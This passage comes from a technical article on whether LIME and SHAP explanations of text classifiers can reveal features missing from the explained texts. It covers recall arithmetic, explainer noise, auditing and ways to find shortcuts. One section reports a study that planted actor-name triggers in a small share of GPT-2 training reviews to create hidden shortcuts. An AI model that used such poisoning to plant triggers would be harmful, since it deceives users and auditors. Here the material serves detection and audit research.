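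In the first step, SASC runs three-word phrases from a corpus through the function. It draws 30 at random from the 50 with the highest values, and a language model, GPT-3 in this case, summarises them to produce five candidate descriptions. In the second step, GPT-3 writes 20 sentences for each candidate, half of which fit the description. The candidate's score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(\text{Text}^+)-f(\text{Text}^-)\bigr]}{\sigma_f},$$

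where $f$ is the function, $\text{Text}^+$ stands for the sentences that fit and $\text{Text}^-$ for those that don't. Dividing by $\sigma_f$, the standard deviation of the function's values on the corpus, puts different functions on the same scale. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

The researchers built 54 functions, each from a dataset with a simple description such as "related to math". Each function measures how close a text is in meaning to its description, so the right answer is known. In the default setting, the phrases came from the function's own dataset. In the restricted setting, they came from a dataset chosen at random from the 54. A third setting used the function's own dataset but added strong random noise to the function's values in the first step. As a baseline, the researchers also tried the first step alone. The table shows how often the resulting description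 was essentially right.

| Setting | SASC | First step only |
|---|---|---|
| Own dataset | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Randomly chosen dataset | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Own dataset, noisy values | 67.9% | 45.6% |

Changing the corpus lowered SASC's success rate by 21.6 percentage points and the baseline's by 21.3. These are averages over all 54 functions and three repetitions, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. SASC failed on a third of the functions with the randomly chosen corpus, but it already failed on about 12% with the right one. For example, it returned only "language" for a function that responds to ungrammatical text.

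The second step raised accuracy by 22 points when the values were noisy and by 13 points in each of the other two settings. It made up for much of the accuracy lost to noise, but almost none of the accuracy lost to the wrong corpus. This is probably because noise mixes good and bad candidates, and the second step can pick out a good one, but a corpus that contains nothing about mathematics may yield no good candidates. Singh and colleagues note that the corpus limits which explanations are possible, and give mathematics as their example.

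SASC still got two-thirds of the descriptions right with the randomly chosen corpus. Some of the 54 datasets may overlap in subject, and the functions also give higher scores to phrases closer in meaning to what they detect. A phrase about measurements is probably closer to "related to math" than one about weddings, so the highest-ranked phrases can hint at the answer even if none of them is about mathematics. The shop classifier, by contrast, responds to "refund" but not to "money back", so texts that contain only near-synonyms can't show that it responds to the word.

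This study is the closer of the two to the cross-dataset test, because the functions stay the same, the answers are known and only the source of the phrases changes. But SASC produces a description that a person marks as right or wrong, not a ranking of words. Its second step also queries the function with newly written sentences, which can contain words that the corpus lacks. LIME and the deletion-based versions of SHAP query only copies of the supplied texts with words deleted or masked. The fall of about 22 points is good evidence that an unsuitable corpus can hide what a function responds to, but it is not an estimate of how far agreement would fall for LIME or SHAP.

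### Comparisons that lack a true list

In other studies, researchers change the dataset and examine the explanations without knowing which features the model uses. Firmawan and Darnoto's study covers SHAP, two very different datasets and a measure of agreement, but it is not the cross-dataset test. They trained and evaluated four language models, including BERT and the newer DeBERTa, on IMDb film reviews and on Twitter posts labelled as hate speech or not. They report that agreement fell when the domain changed.

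But the agreement is between SHAP and attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. Researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's output. If the two rankings diverge on Twitter posts, SHAP or attention may have become worse, or both may have changed. Two methods can also agree perfectly and miss the same word, because neither can assign importance to a word that isn't in the text.

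The tasks differ as well. A model trained to recognise hate speech learns different words from one trained to recognise praise, so the texts may not be the only cause of a difference between the two datasets. It is also unclear how well the models learned the second task. Only 5.8% of the posts count as hate speech, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 94% of the time, while the best model reached 91.3%. Firmawan and Darnoto removed highly ranked words and found that SHAP was more faithful than attention on both datasets, but that test can't reveal a word missing from the texts.

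*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the distributions of explanations on old and new data to detect when a model is receiving unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, the new data on income included a group of people absent from the old data. SHAP and LIME detected such changes about equally well, but LIME took much longer to run, and its scores depend on how it defines nearby examples, which can cause false alarms or missed changes. The experiments used tables of numbers and categories, not text. The paper treats a difference between the two sets of explanations as information about the data, and both sets may be accurate.

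Differences between datasets can even help to find shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a 2022 method by Wang and colleagues that automatically detects misleading patterns by comparing a model's word scores across datasets. It assumes that at least one dataset is free of the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when the pattern comes from how people wrote or labelled the examples, because several datasets may share the same procedure.

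The same overlap can make a cross-dataset test look reassuring. If the analyst had explained the shop classifier with reviews from a second online shop, "refund", "broken" and "sturdy" would probably all have appeared again, and agreement might not have fallen.

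## How much of a fall in agreement is due to missing words?

Agreement can fall in the swapped condition because words are missing from the texts, but also because the explainer overlooks words that the texts do contain. To separate the two causes, an analyst needs to count how many ground-truth features occur in the texts and how many of those the ranking recovers.

### Splitting recall into two factors

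Let $F$ be the set of ground-truth features, $V$ the words in the explanation texts and $T$ the top words in the ranking. With deletion, every word in $T$ is also in $V$, so recall splits into two factors:

$$\frac{|F\cap T|}{|F|}=\frac{|F\cap V|}{|F|}\times\frac{|F\cap T|}{|F\cap V|}.$$

The first factor is coverage, which sets the maximum recall. The second is covered recall, which is recall among the features that the texts contain.

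Suppose a classifier has 20 ground-truth features. The matched texts contain all 20 and the ranking recovers 16, so recall is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. With the swapped texts, the ranking recovers only 4, so recall falls by 0.6 to 0.2. How much of that fall is due to missing words depends on how many of the 20 features the swapped texts contain.

| Features in the swapped texts | Coverage | Covered recall | Fall due to missing words | Fall due to other causes |
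|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

If the texts contain 5 features, the ranking finds four-fifths of them, the same share as in the matched condition, so absence explains the whole fall. If they contain 10, an explainer that still found four-fifths would recover 8 of the 20, for a recall of 0.4. Absence therefore accounts for the drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and other causes for the drop from 0.4 to 0.2. With $c$ for coverage, $r$ for covered recall, and subscripts for the matched and swapped conditions, the general rule is

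$$c_mr_m-c_sr_s=(c_m-c_s)\,r_m+c_s\,(r_m-r_s).$$

This rule changes coverage first and covered recall second. In the case with 10 features, the reverse order would assign 0.2 to absence and 0.4 to other causes. Both splits are valid because the two factors multiply, so part of the fall depends on both. Changing coverage first shows how far recall would have fallen if the swapped texts had only lacked some words, which is usually what an analyst wants to know.

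By this calculation, missing words explain all of the earlier falls for the invented shop and film classifiers, because each ranking found every one of the four heaviest words that appeared in the texts. But those classifiers were linear and their scores were exact and in log-odds, so little else could have lowered agreement.

Covered recall can also rise in the swapped condition, because every missing feature frees a place in the top 20 and a weaker feature may move up to fill it. When covered recall rises, the second term is negative, and the improvement may hide a real loss of accuracy elsewhere.

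### Why an explainer misses words that are present

A feature counts as covered even if it occurs in only one of a thousand texts, but a ranking by summed scores will probably put it near the bottom. A feature's score also depends on the words around it. In the invented review "Never broke", "broke" scored −0.3, although on its own it lowered the log-odds by 2.0. If the swapped texts mostly use a word in combinations that offset its effect, its average score moves closer to zero even though the classifier hasn't changed.

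Classifier outputs can also saturate. LIME explains probabilities by default, and these hardly change when they are near 1. Suppose "great" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "positive". In a review with log-odds of 1.5, deleting it lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.50. In a strongly positive review with log-odds of 5, deleting it lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.971. The score is 14 times smaller for the same weight, so real features can rank lower in a set of strongly worded texts. Explaining log-odds in both conditions removes this problem.

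Tokenisation, the way software divides text into words or pieces, can create false misses. If the ground-truth list contains "refund" and the swapped texts contain "refunds", the classifier may split "refunds" into "refund" and "s" and respond to the first piece. An explainer that scores whole words will report "refunds", and an exact comparison with the list will count a miss. Splitting both the list and the texts with the classifier's tokeniser before calculating coverage shows whether the feature is absent.

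### Unfamiliar texts

A classifier may also behave erratically on texts unlike those it learned from, and deleting words creates such texts even in the matched condition. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". In its method, a language model fills the gaps with fluent words instead. On 150 texts, the method's scores matched human highlights 34% better than LIME's on film-review sentences and 135% better on ungrammatical sentences. But human highlights measure how plausible an explanation is, so this is weak evidence that texts with deleted words make LIME miss words the classifier uses.

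Two papers give more direct evidence that the variants matter. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that texts with erased or masked words often fell outside the range familiar to Gemma, a Google language model. *LIPEx* (2023) restricted LIME to variants close to the original text, and LIME's top words soon changed. LIME's usual ranking therefore depends heavily on the variants with the most words missing, which are also the least natural.

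Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure one form of this problem, a systematic drift towards one class as features disappear. In their example, a network detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant areas are masked, although the tumour is still visible. If $p_k$ is the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of inputs with features removed, the drift is

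$$\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The measure of drift is zero when removing words leaves the share of texts assigned to each class unchanged. For a language model answering medical exam questions, it was still 0.17 after the researchers had retrained the model on questions with words removed. A classifier that divides intact texts evenly between two classes would reach 0.17 if it assigned about 78% of the texts with words removed to one class. Adjusting the model's outputs with a simple linear formula reduced the drift without retraining, and on brain scans it also improved LIME and SHAP explanations.

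Deletion causes some drift in the matched condition too, so only additional drift in the swapped condition can help explain a fall in agreement. An analyst can calculate the measure for both sets of texts. The comparison should remove the same share of features from both, because Sridhar and colleagues found that drift depends strongly on that share.

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested whether explanations get worse on unfamiliar texts. They trained BERT on one dataset, kept it fixed, and explained its outputs on that dataset and two others. None of their five explainers was LIME or SHAP. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is based on how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the top-ranked words are masked. To their surprise, comprehensiveness was often higher on the other two datasets. The table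 shows the results for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, with DeepLIFT as the explainer.

| Texts explained | DeepLIFT | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The classifier was more sensitive to any masking on the film texts, even of random words, and the apparent improvement disappears once the effect of random masking is subtracted. In another pairing, random words scored 0.27 and DeepLIFT 0.25. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same six datasets and found the opposite, with explanations mostly more faithful on the classifier's own dataset, except for Yelp. The size and even the direction of the effect therefore remain uncertain.

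### How much LIME changes from run to run

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different scores. Patel (2026) measured this variation in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, using census records with 12 features. Only the random seed, which determines the random draws, changed between runs. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

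Texts usually have many more than 12 features, so 5,000 variants provide less information about each one. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default 5,000 variants, the explanation of a given report changed between runs. Repeatable results required about 50,000 variants and several minutes of computing per report.

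In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) used between 1,000 and 7,000 variants and compared the resulting explanations with the default one. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which were the longest texts. These figures include runs with far fewer variants than the default, so they probably overstate the difference between two default runs. They still suggest that noise alone can make agreement lower for long reviews than for short posts.

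The size of the noise also depends on how it is measured. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME's ranked lists of words for a description of symptoms before and after small changes of wording, such as replacing "vomit" with "puked". The similarity of the two lists was 0.75 on a measure that gives most weight to the top words, but 0.10 on one based on Kendall's tau, which penalises every change of position. A fall in recall can therefore be compared only with noise that is also measured by recall.

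Noise in single explanations partly averages out in a global ranking. If a word occurs in 100 texts and the errors are independent, the random error in its mean score is a tenth of the error in one text. Noise is therefore most likely to displace features that occur in only a few of the swapped texts.

### When explainers disagree about the same texts

Using more variants cannot remove the differences between explainers, because LIME and SHAP weight the variants differently. On credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. On another credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that only six of the top ten were shared.

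These overlaps limit how accurate the two explainers can be on average. Suppose they share 6 of their top 10 features, and the true list also has 10. At best, the true list contains all 6 shared features and 4 of the 8 that appear in only one explainer's list. The two explainers' lists then contain 16 correct features in total, an average of 8 out of 10. In general, if the explainers share a fraction $s$ of their top $k$ features, their average recall on a true list of $k$ features is at most $(1+s)/2$. This limit is 0.9 and 0.8 for the two credit datasets, so at least one explainer must miss true features on each, even though no features are absent from the data.

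Disagreement can be greater for text. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on a classifier of news articles. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words (about a quarter of an average text) held the same rank in both lists. Over all words, the rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. The researchers used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

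Disagreement alone does not show which explainer is wrong. To find out, the analyst needs a list of true features, such as the one Naylor and colleagues had for their hospital note. An explainer's errors add to the fall in agreement only if they grow in the swapped condition, or if the analyst uses LIME for one set of texts and SHAP for the other.

Running both explainers on both sets of texts helps check whether missing words account for the whole fall. Missing words put the same upper limit on recall for LIME and for any version of SHAP that deletes or masks words. If both start at the same recall, and LIME's falls by 0.6 while SHAP's falls by only 0.2, missing words cannot fully explain LIME's fall.

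### Controls that separate the causes

The arithmetic assumes that the covered features are as easy to find as the others. An analyst can drop this assumption by restricting the ground truth to the vocabulary that both sets of texts share. Suppose the swapped texts contain 10 of the 20 features, and the matched ranking found 9 of those 10 and 7 of the other 10. If the 4 features recovered from the swapped texts were all among the 9, the ranking lost 7 features because they were absent and 5 for other reasons. The fall of 0.6 then splits into 0.35 and 0.25, instead of the 0.40 and 0.20 that the arithmetic gives. This control needs no new explanations, but when the texts share only a few features, one word found or missed by chance can change the result considerably.

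Two further controls change the texts. The first keeps only the matched texts that contain none of the true features missing from the swapped texts. Both sets then lack the same features, but the type of text in the matched set hasn't changed. Excluding all 20 true features would make the control uninformative, because recall would be zero by definition. Filtering can also discard a lot of data. If each of ten features occurs independently in 10% of reviews, only 35% of the reviews contain none of them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

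The second control inserts the missing words into the swapped texts, which restores coverage but keeps the unfamiliar style and subject. For the shop classifier, "Great cast but boring plot" might become "Great cast but boring plot, I want a refund". If the split into 0.4 and 0.2 is right, and the explainer finds inserted words as often as other words in the same texts, the four conditions should give these values for recall:

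| | All 20 features present | Only 10 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Matched texts | 0.8 (original) | 0.4 (after filtering) |
| Swapped texts | 0.4 (after insertion) | 0.2 (original) |

The table also shows why the split depends on the order. Removing words from the matched texts lowers agreement by 0.4, while removing them from the swapped texts lowers it by only 0.2, because the explainer would have missed more of them there anyway. If the swapped texts contained 5 features and missing words were the only cause of the fall, filtering would lower agreement on the matched texts to 0.2 and insertion would raise agreement on the swapped texts to 0.8.

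Inserted words need natural sentences around them, or the control will introduce the erratic outputs it is meant to keep constant. The procedure Ravuru and Srivastava used to remove patterns can be adapted for this. One language model makes a small edit, a program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If an edit is rejected, the first model tries again with feedback. For insertion, the program would check that the word is present, and the second model would check that the rest of the text keeps its meaning. Their default procedure removes several patterns at once, which makes it harder to attribute an effect to any one of them, so it is safer to insert one feature into each copy. The analyst should also insert words that the classifier ignores, at the same rate. If those words rise in the ranking too, the explainer is responding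 to the insertion itself.

To measure how much agreement varies when nothing else changes, the analyst runs the explainer on the matched texts several times with different seeds. Ideally, the analyst also runs it on a second random sample from the same dataset, since the choice of texts also affects agreement. Patel used repeated seeds to judge the effect of rounding people's ages into broad groups. The change in LIME's score for age exceeded its normal variation between runs in only two of six settings. Without the repeated runs, the changes in the other four could have been mistaken for effects of the rounding.

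A random-word baseline shows the recall expected by chance. If the matched texts contain 5,000 different words, including all 20 features, a random list of 20 words will include 0.08 features on average. If the swapped texts contain only 500 different words, including 5 features, the average is 0.2. Both are negligible beside the 4 features that the swapped ranking recovered. But if the swapped texts contained only 50 different words, including 5 features, a random list of 20 would include 2 features on average, so half of the ranking's apparent success could be luck.

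High coverage in the swapped texts is the simplest sign that absence is not the main cause. In the case with 18 of the 20 features present, missing words account for only 0.08 of the fall. Absence is also not the main cause if recall stays near 0.8 after filtering the matched texts, or if most of the fall remains when only shared features count. A fall no larger than the variation between seeds needs no explanation. Recall that stays low after insertion is harder to interpret, because saturation or awkward edits can also hide the effect of the inserted words. The analyst can check by querying the classifier with and without each word. If its log-odds change sharply but the word stays low in the ranking, the classifier still responds to the word and the explainer or the ranking rule has missed it.

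## What does an audit show when its texts lack the shortcut?

To measure coverage, an analyst needs a list of the features the classifier uses. An auditor checking another company's classifier for shortcuts has no such list, because the purpose of the audit is to find the unwanted features. If a shortcut never occurs in the auditor's texts, LIME and the deletion-based versions of SHAP can score only other words, which may all look sensible.

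Suppose the invented shop once gave customers a voucher for writing a review. Most of these reviews were positive and mentioned the voucher, so the classifier also learned a weight of +3.0 for "voucher". An auditor explains its outputs on 500 reviews from before the scheme, finds that the top words are "great", "broken", "sturdy" and "refund", and approves the classifier. Later a customer writes "Arrived broken, used my voucher". The log-odds of "positive" are −2.5 + 3.0 = 0.5, so the classifier labels the complaint positive, with a probability of 0.62. Without "voucher", the probability would be 0.08.

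Bayes' rule shows how much the auditor learned about this flaw. If $E$ stands for the explanations, then

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid E)}{P(\text{sound}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{flawed})}{P(E\mid\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}.$$

Classifiers A and B differed only on texts containing "refund". Similarly, a sound version of this classifier, which ignores "voucher", would produce the same explanations on the 500 reviews. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1. If the auditor put the chance of such a shortcut at 20% before the audit, it is still 20% afterwards.

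Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) describe the same situation with pictures in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A company trains an image classifier on horse pictures that have a copyright tag. The user who receives the model has no tagged pictures, so the predictions are accurate and the explanations highlight the horse. Once the model is in use, it labels tagged pictures of cats as horses. Linhardt and colleagues consider this likely in practice, because many users rely on models trained by others and cannot see all the training data.

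### A planted actor in film reviews

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* reports measurements for text, using IMDb film reviews. The researchers used software to find actors' names in the reviews and kept two sentences of each review. For each model, they arbitrarily chose one "good" and one "bad" actor, such as Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage. They put the good actor's name into a few positive training reviews and the bad actor's name into a few negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. At test time, they ran each review through the model with its original name and with each planted name.

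The table shows average accuracy for four models at each level of planting.

| Share of training reviews with the shortcut | All reviews, original names | Negative reviews, original names | Negative reviews, "good" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.1% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% | 77.0% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 77.4% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

Overall accuracy on reviews with their original names is about 77% in every row, so an auditor who had only such reviews could not tell from accuracy whether a model ignored the planted names or misclassified 96% of negative reviews that named the good actor. A share of 0.3% is only about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews.

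The researchers also looked inside the models and found that a few attention heads in the later layers respond strongly to the planted names and push the output towards a label before the model has read the whole review. In one model, disabling these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy caused by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6. On reviews with their original names, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in either class. The heads responsible for most of the shortcut's effect therefore made almost no difference to predictions on reviews without it.

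This finding led to a new explainer, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which selects the heads that push the output most strongly towards a label and traces their contributions back to pieces of the text. In tests on reviews containing either the planted name or a random one, HTA and LIME separated the two cases better than integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

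They then used each method to explain reviews without an inserted shortcut. They counted how often the method's top five words included a word from a fixed list of strongly positive or negative words, and printed the scores for five negative reviews.

| Method | Sentiment words found | Highest-scoring piece in each of the five reviews |
|---|---|---|
| HTA | 29 | bless, good, 10, director, ino |
| LIME | 29 | then, hopes, vampire, terrible, idiot |
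| Integrated gradients | 16 | One, ere, annoy, one, idiot |

The "10" comes from the rating "4/10", "ino" from "Tarantino" and "ere" from "Gere". A rating is itself a shortcut, since a model can copy it without understanding the review. HTA gave "10" a score of 0.87, far above its top score in any of the other four reviews, while LIME and integrated gradients gave the rating little importance. An auditor using HTA might discover the rating but still learn nothing about the planted actor, whose name does not appear in the reviews. To an auditor using LIME, "terrible" and "idiot" would look like good reasons for a negative label.

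The researchers did this analysis to see what else HTA can find. They did not ask anyone to judge from these lists whether a model was sound, so the study does not show how often auditors would approve a flawed one.

### Test texts that contain the shortcut

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* instead examined how much a known shortcut contributes when it is available. In one experiment, the shortcut was the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews. The researchers removed the word everywhere, then inserted it into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. BERT's accuracy was 63% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36% on test reviews with the pattern reversed.

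*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* ran SHAP on 100 reviews from test sets that contained the shortcut. "Honestly" averaged +1.58 for the five-star rating and −0.85 for the one-star rating, while the average for all other tokens was close to zero. When the researchers replaced the word with 15 similar expressions, such as "frankly speaking", the average score for five stars fell to +0.33. SHAP can make a shortcut easy to see, but less so when the shortcut takes many forms.

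An auditor given the same BERT model and the Yelp reviews with "honestly" removed would not see the score of 1.58, so the result does not show how often SHAP would expose an unknown shortcut in an ordinary audit.

### Earlier experiments, mostly on images

Researchers first studied these problems mainly with pictures. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to photographs of similar bird species. They altered only the photographs labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area, and trained networks to predict the labels. A network could do better than chance only by using the alteration, and 70 of 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy.

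A correct explanation of these 70 networks should put nearly all of its score in the altered area. SHAP did best of five methods, which included LIME, but put an average of only 69% of its score in altered areas that covered 40% of the picture. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME can easily hide an existing watermark but can hardly create a missing one. For a picture without a watermark, the explanation may therefore point to the bird when the reason for the prediction is the missing watermark.

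Their text experiments did not include LIME or SHAP. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A network with an attention mechanism reached over 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Attention did not single out the shortcut even though the texts contained it.

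Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, addressed the auditor's problem directly, using only images. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. Some networks learned to rely on the addition, and others, which the researchers called normal, did not. To imitate an auditor who does not know the shortcut, they took pictures $x$ without it and measured

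$$S\bigl(E(f_{\text{shortcut}},x),\,E(f_{\text{normal}},x)\bigr),$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $S$ is the visual similarity of two explanations. They called this the Cause-for-Concern Measure. A high value means that the flawed network's explanations look like those of a normal network, so nothing would alert the auditor.

For the hospital tag, three of the four heat-map methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, and guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75. None of the four was LIME or SHAP. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and more than 0.75 is high. They still concluded that the methods did not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Low similarity would not have been enough to reveal one, because two normal networks trained from different starting points may also have different explanations.

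Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not told about possible shortcuts gave the flawed classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions. With each of three kinds of explanation, the median fell to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so they were more cautious but did not reject it. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the possible shortcuts and used a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

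### A reply with a different measure

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a workshop paper in CEUR volume 3318, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They built an ideal heat map that exposes the shortcut wherever possible, and a useless one made of random noise. The Cause-for-Concern Measure was 0.991 for the ideal heat map and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. The units also differ between kinds of explanation, so scores for different kinds can't be compared directly.

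The Explainer Divergence Score measures how accurately a second classifier can tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. The score is computed on networks the classifier has not seen, and 0.5 means guessing. For each shortcut, the experiment used 100 networks trained with it and 100 trained without it. The second classifier was trained on 70 of each and tested on the remaining 30 of each. All the pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes.

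The judge did better than chance even on pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 59% to 69% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain information about unknown shortcuts, often in a form that people cannot see.

This does not contradict the calculation for "voucher", which compared two classifiers that agree on every text without the word. Real networks rarely meet that condition, because learning a shortcut can change what else they learn. The first fraction in Bayes' rule may then differ from 1, but an auditor can use the difference only if they know what it looks like. The judge learned this from 70 networks with the same type of shortcut and 70 without it, but an auditor usually has one classifier and no examples of its unknown flaw.

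The result may also be weaker for text. Every picture has pixels where a stripe would go, and a heat map can score them. A review without "voucher" has no corresponding place for LIME to score, so any trace of the shortcut would have to appear in the scores of other words.

### What the auditor can report

A clean explanation shows only that the explainer found no word in the audit texts with a large and suspicious effect. Even this result depends on how well the explainer works. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" first, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the explainer highlights it. A successful dry run on texts with the feature shows that the explainer can find such features when they are present, but it does not show whether the audit texts contain the real classifier's shortcuts.

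The auditor can conclude more if the texts are a random sample of those the classifier will receive. A sample of 1,000 texts has only about a 5% chance of missing a shortcut that occurs in 0.3% of incoming texts. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence against any one shortcut that occurs in more than 0.3% of incoming texts, if the auditor would notice it in a single explanation. If the classifier had 100 independent shortcuts, each in 0.3% of texts, the sample would still miss about five on average. The calculation doesn't apply to the shop's 500 old reviews, because they are not a random sample of the reviews customers write now.

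Suspected words that are missing from the texts should count as untested. Ravuru and Srivastava's screening step takes texts that contain a suspicious pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern. If no text contains "voucher", the step cannot test that word. Their method found no exploited shortcuts in sentiment classifiers, and this result is easier to interpret than a list of sensible words because it refers to specific patterns they tested.

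Linhardt and colleagues respond to the same uncertainty by changing the model. They multiply the activation $a_i$ of each neuron in a layer by

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda},$$

where the average runs over the user's data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. With $\lambda=1$, a neuron with an average squared activation of 4 keeps 80% of its output, while one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. Behaviour that the user's data never trigger is therefore largely switched off. In experiments on images and text, this made models rely much less on hidden shortcuts. But it can also weaken sound features that the data happen to lack. If the shop applied it using film reviews, the classifier might lose its response to "refund" along with its response to "voucher".

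The audit report should state where the texts came from, when they were written and how the auditor selected them. It should describe any cleaning, since removing headers or ratings, or cutting reviews to two sentences, can also remove a shortcut. It should list every word in the texts, with the number of texts containing it, so that anyone who later suspects a word can check whether the audit covered it. It should also give the explainer's settings, including the class explained, any background data, how many words it displayed per text and how it combined their scores. For the shop, the finding might read: "In 500 reviews written before the voucher scheme, all the high-scoring words described products or customers' experiences with them. We did not test words that are missing from the attached list."

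## How can a feature be found when no available text contains it?

If the shop's auditor suspects that an untested word matters, they have to put it into the classifier's input or study the classifier without relying on reviews. Explaining the same 500 reviews again will not show whether the word matters. The main methods differ in what they require and what they can miss.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can still miss |
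|---|---|---|
| Add training or deployment texts | Access to the texts | Rare words, and words not yet in use |
| Test every vocabulary word | One query per word | Features made of several words |
| Search for the input that best fits a class | Usually the classifier's gradients | Weaker features, and features spread over many words |
| Generate new texts | A text generator | Words the generator is unlikely to write |
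| Read the weights | The model itself | In a neural network, which words matter |

### More texts

Training texts are the most useful texts to add. If a classifier learned only from its training data, every word it has learned to use occurs there. The analyst can explain a selection of these texts, but the selection should contain every word in the vocabulary at least once, because a random sample can miss rare words. A classifier built on a pretrained language model may also respond to words that occurred only in its earlier training. After learning about "refund" from the shop's reviews, it may react to "reimbursement" as well.

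Outsiders often cannot get the training texts. One substitute is the texts the classifier receives in daily use, but these cannot include words that customers will only start using next year.

### Every word in the vocabulary

A classifier will accept any text, including a single word. The analyst can therefore test every word in a dictionary, either alone or in a neutral sentence. For the invented shop classifier, including its weight of +3.0 for "voucher", a few of the results would look like this:

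| Text | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel came on Tuesday | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| The parcel came on Tuesday, refund | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| The parcel came on Tuesday, broken | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| The parcel came on Tuesday, voucher | +3.0 | 0.95 |
| The parcel came on Tuesday, plot | +0.1 | 0.52 |

Each change in log-odds equals the word's weight, so the test recovers every weight without using any product reviews. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it needs only 20,000 queries, as many as LIME uses by default to explain four reviews.

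The test works this well only because the shop classifier scores each word independently. Suppose a second invented classifier adds 2.0 to the log-odds when a text contains both "not" and "bad", but adds nothing when it contains only one of them.

| Text | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Verdict: | 0.0 |
| Verdict: not | 0.0 |
| Verdict: bad | 0.0 |
| Verdict: not bad | 2.0 |

Testing "not" and "bad" separately gives zero for each, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores them. SHAP would give each word a score of 1.0 if it received the text "not bad". An ordinary explainer with a suitable text can therefore detect this feature, even though testing every word in the vocabulary on its own would miss it.

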